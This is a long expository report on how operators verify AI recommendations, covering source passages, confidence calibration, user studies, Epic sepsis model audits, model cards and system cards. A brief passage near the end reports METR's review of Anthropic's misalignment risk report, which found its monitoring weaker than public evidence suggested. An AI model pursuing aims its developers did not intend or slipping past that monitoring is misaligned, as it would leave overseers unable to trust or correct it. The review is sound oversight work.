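Suppose a customer has bought made-to-measure curtains, and the reply drafted for her allows her to return the order within 14 days. The search finds clause 7, which allows returns within 14 days, but misses clause 19, which excludes made-to-measure goods without mentioning returns or 14 days. The clerk checks the reply against clause 7 and approves it, missing the error. A second search based on the customer's question and the type of goods might have found clause 19. The clerk might also have found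 it through a link that opened clause 7 within the full contract, if there was time to read on.

Selected evidence can also reverse the meaning of its source. The windmill claim in Warren and colleagues' experiment, that a windmill might never generate the energy used to build it, came from a shortened quotation. The original said this only of badly placed windmills, and added that one on a good site could make up the energy within three years. Anyone who checked the claim against the shortened version would have found that it matched.

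### Answers that combine many facts

Some answers can't be checked against a single passage. A participant in the CSIRO experiment needed only one line to check that a study took place in Scotland. Checking a main finding took more work. One such finding was that feeding predators reduced attacks on nests from 53 to 22 per cent and increased the number of chicks per hen by 130 per cent. The participant had to confirm each figure and decide whether this was the main finding.

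When Irons and colleagues separated simple answers from lists and summaries, the type of support made no significant difference to accuracy on the simple ones. On lists and summaries, people with the full document were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. The document group also scored higher than people with passages, but that difference could have been due to chance. The explanation group accepted far more of these answers than the other groups. The passage group accepted fewer than the document group, perhaps because people rejected answers that three paragraphs could not fully confirm. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

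A designer can make a summary easier to check by attaching a source passage to each claim. If a summary contains 20 claims and each takes 33 seconds to check, checking them all takes 11 minutes. That may still be quicker than writing the summary, but an operator in a hurry will probably check only a few. The operator also can't tell from the passages whether the summary is complete. A list of threats to a bird may omit the most serious one even if every item is correct. To notice the omission, the operator has to read the source document or already know the subject.

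### When there is nothing to check against

Most recommendations combine facts that an operator can check now with predictions that she cannot. Suppose a system advises a pilot to divert because fog will close the destination airport. She can check the fuel on board and the runway length at the alternate airport. She can compare the fog forecast with a second one, but if both use the same weather data, they may contain the same error. A good screen would show the facts and the forecast separately, so that confirming the fuel and runway length does not make her more confident about the fog.

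In a hospital, whether a doctor can check a prediction depends on what the system predicts. If it warns that a patient has an infection, the doctor can examine him and order tests. If it predicts that he will be back in hospital within a month, she can confirm his age, diagnosis and previous admissions, but she still won't know whether the prediction is correct. Her decision then depends on how often such predictions have come true, which isn't in his record.

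## Showing how sure the system is

Many systems show a confidence figure, which is their own estimate of the chance that a recommendation is right. An operator could use an accurate figure to decide which cases to check, and how far to rely on a forecast that she cannot check.

### Where the figure comes from

A program that sorts cases into categories usually calculates a score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. If an image classifier assigns 70 per cent to melanoma, 20 to a harmless mole and 10 to everything else, it reports melanoma with 70 per cent confidence. The conversion does not guarantee that diagnoses reported with 70 per cent confidence will be right seven times out of ten.

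*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) lists three ways to estimate how sure a language model is. Developers can use the probability the model gave each word as it wrote, ask the model how sure it is, or repeat the same question and see how often the answers agree. Word probabilities partly reflect wording, because a model that could equally well write "doctor" or "physician" gives each a low probability even if the fact is certain. A self-reported figure is text the model generates, like its answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), for example, has the model reply with only a whole number from 0 to 100.

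*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that rewording the request for a confidence figure can change the figure enough to move an answer across a threshold. Asking the same question repeatedly can also mislead, because the model may make the same mistake every time. The methods can also disagree widely. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, answered 16 per cent of ten-option questions correctly. The confidence implied by its word probabilities differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 50 percentage points, and its self-reported confidence differed by 78. If the model was overconfident throughout, its self-reported confidence averaged about 94 per cent.

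### Calibration and its limits

A system is calibrated if 80 per cent of the recommendations it marks as 80 per cent certain are right, and the same holds at every other level of certainty. The table shows 1,000 fictional recommendations from an overconfident system.

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 450 | 90% | 5 points |
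| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 200 | 90 | 45% | 15 points |
| Average 83.5% | 1,000 | 750 | 75% | 8.5 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of recommendations, and here it is 8.5 points. The supplier could remove it by changing the displayed figures from 95, 80 and 60 per cent to 90, 70 and 45. The figures would then be accurate, but the same cases would still look doubtful.

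The confidence figures can also be judged by how well they separate right recommendations from wrong ones. A common measure of this is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right recommendation has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In this example it is 0.74 both before and after the correction.

Suppose two systems are each right in 90 of 100 cases, and both are perfectly calibrated. The first shows 90 per cent confidence in every case, so its AUC is 0.5 and the operator has no reason to check one case rather than another. The second shows 99 per cent in 80 cases and 54 per cent in the other 20, and about nine of its ten errors are among those 20.

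In practice, a model can report nearly the same confidence for every case and also be poorly calibrated. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested three fairly cheap models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 318 cases that patients had photographed themselves. The models' confidence in their first-choice diagnosis averaged 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 and had little relation to how sure dermatologists were about the same case. A clinic that referred only the cases where a model had low confidence would therefore fail to send many of the hard ones to a specialist. When the best model rated its confidence 5 out of 5, at least one of the three dermatologists who reviewed the case had listed the same diagnosis only 67 per cent of the time. For the worst model, the figure was 47 per cent. Dermatologists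 often disagree with each other, so some of the unlisted diagnoses may have been right.

### Right on average, wrong for this patient

A system that is calibrated across all its cases may not be calibrated for a subgroup of them. Suppose a system shows 90 per cent confidence for each of 800 adults and 200 children, and is right for 760 of the adults and 140 of the children. It is right in 90 per cent of all cases, but in 95 per cent of the adults and only 70 per cent of the children. A doctor on the children's ward who relied on the 90 per cent figure would check too few of the system's recommendations.

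Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. *Hemoptysis risk in hospitalized patients with bronchiectasis* tested a model that predicts which patients with a chronic lung disease will cough up blood. In a new group of patients, the average predicted risk was about 36 per cent, close to the observed rate of about 34 per cent. But the model overestimated the risk for the third of patients with the lowest predicted risk, predicting 21 per cent when only 3 per cent coughed up blood. It underestimated the risk for the highest third, predicting 51 per cent when the observed rate was 66 per cent.

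One response is to require calibration within subgroups too, an approach that *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) traces to 2017 work by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. Checking this takes many cases from each group, and someone has to choose which groups to examine and the right outcome to compare the predictions with. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) describes a health score that predicted costs about equally well across racial groups. Black patients incurred lower costs at the same level of illness, so the score understated their need for care. Comparing the score with costs alone could not reveal this.

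A model can also lose its calibration when conditions change. Suppose a model developed in a hospital where 20 per cent of patients have a disease gives a patient a 50 per cent risk. In a hospital where only 5 per cent have the disease, the same evidence justifies a risk of about 17 per cent, provided the disease looks the same in both places. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) works through a similar shift in which accuracy falls only modestly but calibration error rises from 1 to 15 points. Better treatment can also upset calibration. *Novel therapies improve prognosis of IgAN* found that an established risk tool for a kidney disease overestimated the five-year risk of patients who had newer drugs.

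Correcting a model's confidence may not help if its inputs later change. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers used clear satellite images to correct a model's confidence. On very cloudy images, its calibration error was 40 points both before and after the correction.

### What people do with a confidence figure

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. On their own, participants were right 65 per cent of the time and the AI was right 75 per cent of the time. Half the participants saw a well-calibrated confidence figure for each case. They chose the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent, and seemed to choose it less often when it was below 60. This was a sensible use of the figure, but their final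 answers were no more accurate than those of people who had not seen it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were difficult for people and for the AI. Most participants had already reached the AI's answer when its confidence was very high, and their own answers were no better than the AI's when its confidence was low. Participants also had no way to investigate further, whereas a doctor who receives a doubtful alert can order a blood test.

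In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of misleading confidence figures. They had 126 people identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60, 70 or 80 per cent, depending on the version. People followed wrong advice 41 per cent of the time with the overconfident version, compared with 28 per cent with the calibrated one. The underconfident version led people to reject more correct advice. Only 26 per cent of those with the overconfident version noticed that its confidence didn't match its accuracy.

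The researchers then told another 126 people how the AI's confidence compared with its accuracy and gave them feedback on practice cases. This time 74 per cent recognised the overconfidence, but they also lost trust in the AI's answers and did no better overall. A supplier who knows the confidence figures are too high should therefore correct them rather than add a warning.

Professionals can also accept wrong answers when the system shows how uncertain it is. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells using a model that showed uncertainty scores. They agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. The study is very small and had no comparison without scores, so it cannot show whether the scores helped.

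### How users read a language model's certainty

Users of language models often see no confidence figure and judge from the text how sure the model is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people's estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than guessing (AUC 0.59 to 0.60). The models' internal probabilities did better (AUC 0.75 to 0.78), but users never saw them. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

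The researchers also had the models begin with phrases such as "I am not sure". When they analysed only the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were considerably better, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 per cent of the time, against 39 per cent for the model. The models are old, but a newer one would not give its users the knowledge they lack.

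A system's wording can mislead people in several languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) found that about 15 per cent of GPT-4o's most strongly worded answers were wrong, ranging from 11 per cent in English to 18 per cent in Mandarin. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but bilingual participants were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English translation. Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones, so leaving out expressions of certainty does not solve the problem.

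Some sentences in a long answer may be less reliable than others, so Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed displays of uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. The answers came with either no uncertainty information, one uncertainty figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of the argument, or shading on each word. Participants could follow links and search the web.

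| | No figure | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Final answers correct | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading each word made people accept more answers overall, with no sign that the effect depended on whether the answers were right. People who saw a confidence figure for each step opened fewer links and made fewer searches, perhaps because the display itself felt like a check. The figures came from common methods that often overstate confidence, so more accurate figures might have helped more.

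### When two parts of a system disagree

Some systems combine several types of data, such as an X-ray and laboratory results, into one recommendation. The operator might want to know if the X-ray alone points one way and the laboratory results another. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of showing a separate verdict for each type of data. Its 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 assessed each car from the photographs, from the specifications, and from both together. All participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones.

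| | Combined verdict only | Separate verdicts too |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, all cars | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Wrong advice overridden, all cars | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| Right advice accepted, verdicts agree | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Wrong advice overridden, verdicts agree | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Right advice accepted, verdicts disagree | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Wrong advice overridden, verdicts disagree | 46.2% | 46.7% |

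Seeing the separate verdicts made participants accept more correct advice but catch fewer errors. Their d′, a measure of how well they told correct advice from incorrect, stayed at about 0.3. Their behavior changed only for cars on which the photograph and specification verdicts agreed. They seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, though both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes.

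The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Ignoring disagreement was therefore reasonable, and the experiment cannot show what people would do if disagreement predicted errors. Participants also received no feedback from which to learn what disagreement meant.

Suppose a hospital's records show that a system is right in 95 per cent of cases when its parts agree and in 70 per cent when they disagree. Disagreement would then be a good reason to check, and the screen could show both percentages. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the parts' separate results only when they conflict, so that agreement does not reassure people, and explaining what the conflict means for reliability. A second AI model may not serve the same purpose. In earlier work that they cite, a second opinion that disagreed with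 the first system made people rely less on that system, whether or not it was right.

### What to do when confidence is low

Low confidence is a reason to check a recommendation but rarely enough to reject it. If the figure is calibrated, a recommendation with 54 per cent confidence is still right more often than not. The doctor can examine the patient again, order a test, consider the second most likely diagnosis or ask a colleague. Going back to her own first impression may not help, as the income experiment showed.

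A hospital can also send every case below a confidence threshold to a clinician. *MedJev* (2026) describes a model for medical images that was right in 62 per cent of 36,286 test cases. On the 14.4 per cent where it was most confident, it was right 93 per cent of the time. Clinicians would have to handle the other 86 per cent, on which the model's accuracy works out at about 57 per cent. Even among the confident answers, 7 per cent were wrong, well above the 2.5 per cent error rate at which checking became worthwhile in the earlier example.

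*Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes hiding recommendations that fall below a confidence threshold, since clinicians have to verify each one they see. The screen should then make clear that the system has given no answer, or a doctor may take a missing recommendation to mean that nothing is wrong.

### Confident errors

A confidence threshold cannot catch wrong recommendations that come with high confidence, and these can be very common. *VIALS* (2026) tested models on images from the life sciences. Two of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5, gave high confidence to more than 96 per cent of their answers. No model tested was right on more than 30 per cent of its high-confidence answers.

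Better calibration would make confident errors rarer, but operators still could not tell from the display which recommendations were wrong. If a calibrated system gives 80,000 recommendations with 99 per cent confidence, about 800 will be wrong, and the screen will show 99 per cent for those too. The system calculates its confidence from the same data and learned patterns as its answer, so a flaw in either can make the answer wrong and the confidence too high. For example, a program that treats a patient's two-year-old weight as current may calculate the wrong dose and still show high confidence.

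To find these errors, the operator needs information from outside that calculation, such as the date of the weight, a passage from the source document or the result of a separate test. A hospital could also thoroughly check a random sample of confident recommendations. Sampling one in 50 of the 80,000 would take 1,600 checks and find only about 16 of the 800 errors. But if the checks found 80 errors, the hospital would know that the recommendations marked 99 per cent were right only about 95 per cent of the time.

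## Telling operators what tests and audits have found

A hospital that thoroughly checks a random sample of recommendations is carrying out a small audit, and it can learn things that a doctor can't learn from her own patients. For example, she can't count the sepsis cases the system misses, because she gets no alert for them. Auditors can count these cases because they start with all the patients, including those without an alert, and find out afterwards which ones had sepsis.

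Her own experience is also too limited to show how often the alerts are right. Suppose 13 per cent of alerts are correct and every doctor in the hospital has handled 20. About 6 per cent of the doctors will never have seen a correct alert, and about 11 per cent will have seen five or more. The first group may start to ignore the system, while the second may recommend it to colleagues.

### From patients to alerts to correct alerts

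Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's score reached the alert threshold in 6,971 stays, including 843 of those with sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases.

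sensitivity = 843 ÷ 2,552 = 33%

chance that an alert was right = 843 ÷ 6,971 = 12%

By the same counts, a doctor could conclude little from the absence of an alert. There was no alert in 31,484 stays, and 5.4 per cent of those patients had sepsis, compared with 6.6 per cent of all patients. Most of the correct alerts were for patients who got antibiotics in time. Only 183, or about one in 38 of all alerts, were for patients who did not.

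Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. AUC here is the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without.

### The second version at four sites

Version 1 used the same fixed formula everywhere. Version 2, released in November 2022, learns from each hospital's own patients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. At each site, the researchers set the alert threshold to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, then counted the false alarms.

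| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A score of 20 would have set off an alert in Michigan but at none of the other sites. A doctor who moves from Emory to Michigan therefore has to relearn what the score means. She also cannot judge from the AUC how much to trust an alert. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were right than of Oregon's, because far fewer of its patients had sepsis.

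The published figures for Michigan are enough to repeat the 2021 calculation. There were 1,345 visits with sepsis and 31,297 without. Alerts caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases, or 807, and also appeared for 17 per cent of the other visits, or about 5,320. Of these roughly 6,130 alerts, 13 per cent were correct. Among patients without an alert, 2.0 per cent had sepsis, about half the overall rate, so the absence of an alert was now somewhat reassuring.

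Alerts were about as likely to be right as in 2021, but the new version caught many more cases. The two studies defined sepsis differently and used different thresholds, so Wong and colleagues' comparison, which ran both versions on the same patients, is fairer. When each version caught 60 per cent of cases, 7 to 14 per cent of the old version's alerts were right, depending on the site, compared with 13 to 26 per cent of the new version's. The AUC Epic reported for version 2, 0.83 to 0.86, fell within the range that the independent researchers found.

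The last row of the table shows why an operator needs more than the headline figure. The model's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out anyone who developed sepsis in that hour without one. This excluded 30 per cent of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught 60 per cent of the remaining 70 per cent, or 42 per cent of the total. A doctor in the emergency department, where many of these patients arrive, could easily overestimate a system described as having 60 per cent sensitivity.

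She also needs to know what period the figures cover. The 13 per cent counts an alert as right if the patient developed sepsis at any later point in the stay. When the researchers counted every score above the Michigan threshold, only one in 69 was followed by sepsis within four hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint on the same model, found a similar gap. Judged once per patient, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and 14.5 per cent of alerts were right. Judged on every prediction, the AUC was 0.62 and 4 per cent were right. The per-patient figures help in deciding whom to put on a watch list, but a nurse deciding whether to call a doctor now needs the per-prediction figures.

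An audit can also give operators less reason to suspect a problem. Wong and colleagues compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences except those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. But they counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody recognised could not be counted as missed cases.

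By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used version 1. A doctor who reads about "the Epic sepsis model" has to find out which version her hospital uses before she can use any of these numbers.

### Model cards, labels and system cards

Results like these reach hospitals and offices in several kinds of document. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a short standard record to accompany every trained model. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the record's nine sections, which cover the model, its intended use, the groups and conditions that might affect its performance (such as a person's age or the lighting in a photograph), the performance measures, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical questions, and other warnings and advice.

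Under the proposal, developers would report results for combinations of groups as well as for each group alone. Suppose a system makes errors in 4 per cent of cases for young women and older men, and in 16 per cent for older women and young men. If the four groups are equally large, the error rate is 10 per cent for women, for men, for the young and for the old. On a card that reported only those four figures, the system would appear to work equally well for everyone.

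Model cards have several audiences, including developers who compare models and officials who regulate them. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* relays a concern that the cards serve these readers better than they serve the people affected by the model's outputs. A card written for engineers may similarly fail to tell a nurse what to do with a score.

In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) describe the one-page Model Facts label they designed to tell clinicians how and when to use a model's output, and how and when not to. *Accelerating health system innovation*, an account of the work at Duke University where the label originated, compares it to the product information on food and drugs. The label gives the model's name, version and location, a summary, how the model calculates the score, how well it performed,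 directions for use, and warnings.

A fact sheet's warnings can be more useful to an operator than its statistics. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* includes an early fact sheet for a model that predicts which patients will die in hospital. The sheet warns doctors not to use the score to decide who gets into intensive care or to limit anyone's treatment. The model learned from patients who received treatment, so a low predicted risk may mean only that similar patients usually survive when treated.

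Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents called system cards with their major language models. A card covers a general-purpose model and sometimes the safeguards around it, so a law firm and a hospital may receive the same card, which contains no test of either one's work.

| Document | Main readers | Usual length | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developers, buyers, regulators | One or two pages as first proposed | Intended use, data, and results by group and condition |
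| Model Facts label | Clinicians who use the model | One page | Directions, warnings, local version, and performance |
| System card | Researchers, regulators, business customers | Often more than 100 pages | Tests of ability, dangerous uses, honesty and misbehaviour, and a description of safeguards |

### Whether validation should replace explanation

Two papers published in 2021 argue that medicine should rely more on tests of this kind than on explanations. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current explanation methods cannot support decisions about individual patients. A heat map, for example, doesn't show what the model found in the highlighted area, and a doctor is likely to assume that it found what she would have looked for. They consider thorough validation, on both the developer's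 data and data from elsewhere, a more direct way to make systems safe, and warn against requiring explanations.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues object that many explanations of an opaque model's predictions come from a second, simpler model that imitates it. The doctor therefore gets a plausible account of the prediction but only seems to understand it. Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask how well a system works when its intended users use it, and to require clinical trials for at least some of the riskier systems.

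Doctors already accept this standard for many drugs. They prescribe paracetamol because trials show that it relieves pain, although nobody fully understands how. The experiments on explanations also mostly support the two papers. For example, when Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from biased models, heat maps did not protect the clinicians from being misled. One of the models diagnosed pneumonia too readily in patients aged 80 or over, and an external test that reported results by age could have exposed this.

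A model can pass a test on old records and still be dangerous. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* describes a system from a 2015 study that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them. New records from similar hospitals would have confirmed the prediction. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home. To discover this without risking patients, people had to look at what the model had learned, recognise that the pattern made no medical sense as a guide to treatment, and ask where it came from.

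A clinical trial would also have revealed the danger, as Babic and colleagues could reply, but more slowly and only after some patients had been harmed. Trials also test one version of a system under particular conditions, and suppliers may release a new version within months.

The other difficulty is that validation produces rates across many cases, so a doctor in Michigan who knows that 87 per cent of alerts are wrong still has to decide whether the alert for her patient is one of them. The two 2021 papers are persuasive about what a hospital should demand before it installs a system, and buyers should give much more weight to an external test than to an impressive explanation panel. The papers are less useful to the doctor once the system is running. She needs the test results in a form she can apply to a single case, together with the patient's data and any evidence she can check.

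### High averages and unreliable answers

Even an accurate overall result can mislead operators about daily use. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions and gave each question to each model six times. They then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a set four times.

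| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The two GPT-6.2 models' scores differ by half a percentage point on a single try and by 5.5 points when every answer has to be right. The difference matters to an office that wants a model to process the same kind of form all day.

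GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes must be concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. If they were scattered at random, it would get all 16 answers right in about 70 per cent of the sets (0.978¹⁶), but it did so in 92.4 per cent. A document could warn operators about questions that a model nearly always gets wrong, if testers can describe what those questions have in common. Random mistakes are harder to warn about, but an operator may catch them by asking again. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

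Operators cannot easily find these weaknesses by trying a few examples. When one of the 12 best models made any mistakes in a set of four questions, it usually got only one question wrong, so a right answer to one did not reliably show that it would get the others right. People's sense of what is difficult also misleads them. On the questions that Kelly and colleagues considered for the exam, people did best on those about images and worst on mathematics and language, while models did best on mathematics and worst on images. Visual mistakes made up 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers. A clerk who carefully checks a model's arithmetic but only glances at its count of boxes in a photograph may miss the more likely mistake.

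These error rates don't carry over directly to ordinary work, because the researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and the models could not use tools such as a calculator or a search engine. Reliability also depends on the reasoning setting. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 80.5 per cent of sets at the high setting but in only 63.1 per cent at the low one. If an office uses the cheaper low setting, a report on the high one will make its system look more reliable than it is.

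### What published documents leave out

Many model cards do not include even an average test result. Liang and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation empty. Operators most need the last two. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models with little or no documentation. Downloads of those models then rose moderately, which gives developers a reason to write better cards but does not show that anyone who works with the models read them.

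A long and detailed document can leave out important evidence too. In August 2026, Anthropic published a *Risk Report* on whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. In one section, it argued that the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, is low. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the internal version of that section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

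Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader could have checked every statement in the public report and still been too confident in the monitoring. The review was fairly light and relied solely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR states that the company redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

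Anthropic used that power the following month, when it redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers at least know that they cannot check the basis for its conclusions.

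Neither assessment would help a doctor judge a sepsis alert, because both concern far larger risks. But hospitals and offices can use the idea of a redaction statement. A buyer can ask a supplier which test results it left out of its documentation, who made that decision, and whether the outside testers could publish without permission. Legal duties to document a system may also cover some of this information.

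### Getting the findings to operators

Anthropic's *Risk Report* is 186 pages long, according to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post that tries to explain one part of it. At two minutes a page, the report would take more than six hours to read. That may be reasonable for a regulator, but an operator needs a few sentences about the failures she is likely to meet.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) recommends that descriptions of a system's behaviour be actionable, simple enough to remember, and limited to behaviour that is significant because it is common or has serious consequences. An actionable description helps a person decide whether to rely on the system and, if it is wrong, what to do instead. For example, "The score is unreliable until the first blood count is back, so examine feverish new arrivals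 yourself" is actionable, but "AUC 0.82" is not.

The researchers tested short descriptions of how an AI system performed on particular kinds of cases. Their 225 participants judged whether reviews were fake, classified satellite images or identified birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them notice when the AI was wrong and by encouraging them to rely on it for the kinds of cases where it was more accurate than they were.

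Li and colleagues' warning about overconfidence produced no such improvement, probably because it applied to every answer. A description of where the system fails separates the cases where it is more likely to be wrong from the rest, which is what makes information useful under the checking rule.

Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and a description fits 100 cases that contain 30 of the errors. As before, a check costs 20 and catches 80 per cent of errors, and each accepted error costs 1,000. Checking everything costs 30,000, including the errors that the checks miss. If the operator checks only the 100 described cases, she spends 2,000 and accepts 26 errors, for a total of 28,000. If she is busy and recognises only half of those cases, containing 15 errors, she spends 1,000 and accepts 38 errors. The total is then 39,000, which is 9,000 more than if she had ignored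 the description and checked everything. A short description is therefore most useful when software can match it to cases or the operator has practised recognising them.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a way to provide that practice. Their software finds clusters of similar past cases in which people relied on an AI system too much or too little. A language model then describes each cluster, compares cases inside it with similar ones outside, and revises the description until the description distinguishes the two. New users learn the resulting rules in a training session before they start work.

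The training improved accuracy by about 5 per cent when people had to spot traffic lights in blurred pictures, but brought no clear benefit when they answered questions with a language model's help. People who received prompts about when to use the AI, but no training, did worse and took longer. A hospital that adds a line about a known weakness to its alert screen should therefore explain the weakness to staff first, and check afterwards that the line helps.

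The method also needs many cases with known outcomes, and a new version of the AI may fail on different cases. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions in July 2026 and published their results in November. Of the 18 models they tested, 16 came out between those dates. Training based on an older version could teach operators to distrust answers that are now reliable and to accept new kinds of mistake.

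Clinicians seem to want both training and a reminder on the screen. In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study from 2026, they asked for information about the system to always be available in the software, in statistical terms they already know, such as false positives. One suggested holding the training presentation on a day when doctors could use the model straight afterwards. The interviews did not test whether clinicians would use the information.

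### Interfaces and audit documentation compared

The two sources overlap, because a supplier can put test results on a screen and an auditor can test an explanation panel. The table compares them in the form operators usually see. The last row is the least certain, because it draws on interviews, document lengths and experiments with links rather than counts of how many operators read a model card at work.

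| | Explanation interface | Audit-based documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the case | High, because it concerns this patient or file | Low until a person or program matches the case to a group that the auditors tested |
| Coverage of failure modes | Can expose old data, unsupported claims and some odd reasons; cannot show missed cases or error rates | Can show missed cases, weak groups and differences between sites, but only where the auditors looked |
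| Timeliness | Arrives with the recommendation | Describes an earlier period and sometimes an earlier version |
| Independence from the vendor | Usually low, because the vendor designs the display | Low for a vendor's own card, higher for an outside test, and doubtful where the vendor can redact the results |
| Likelihood of being read | High for what is already on the screen, much lower for what is behind a link | Low for a long report, probably higher for a one-page label or a rule taught in training |

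## Fitting the check into the operator's work

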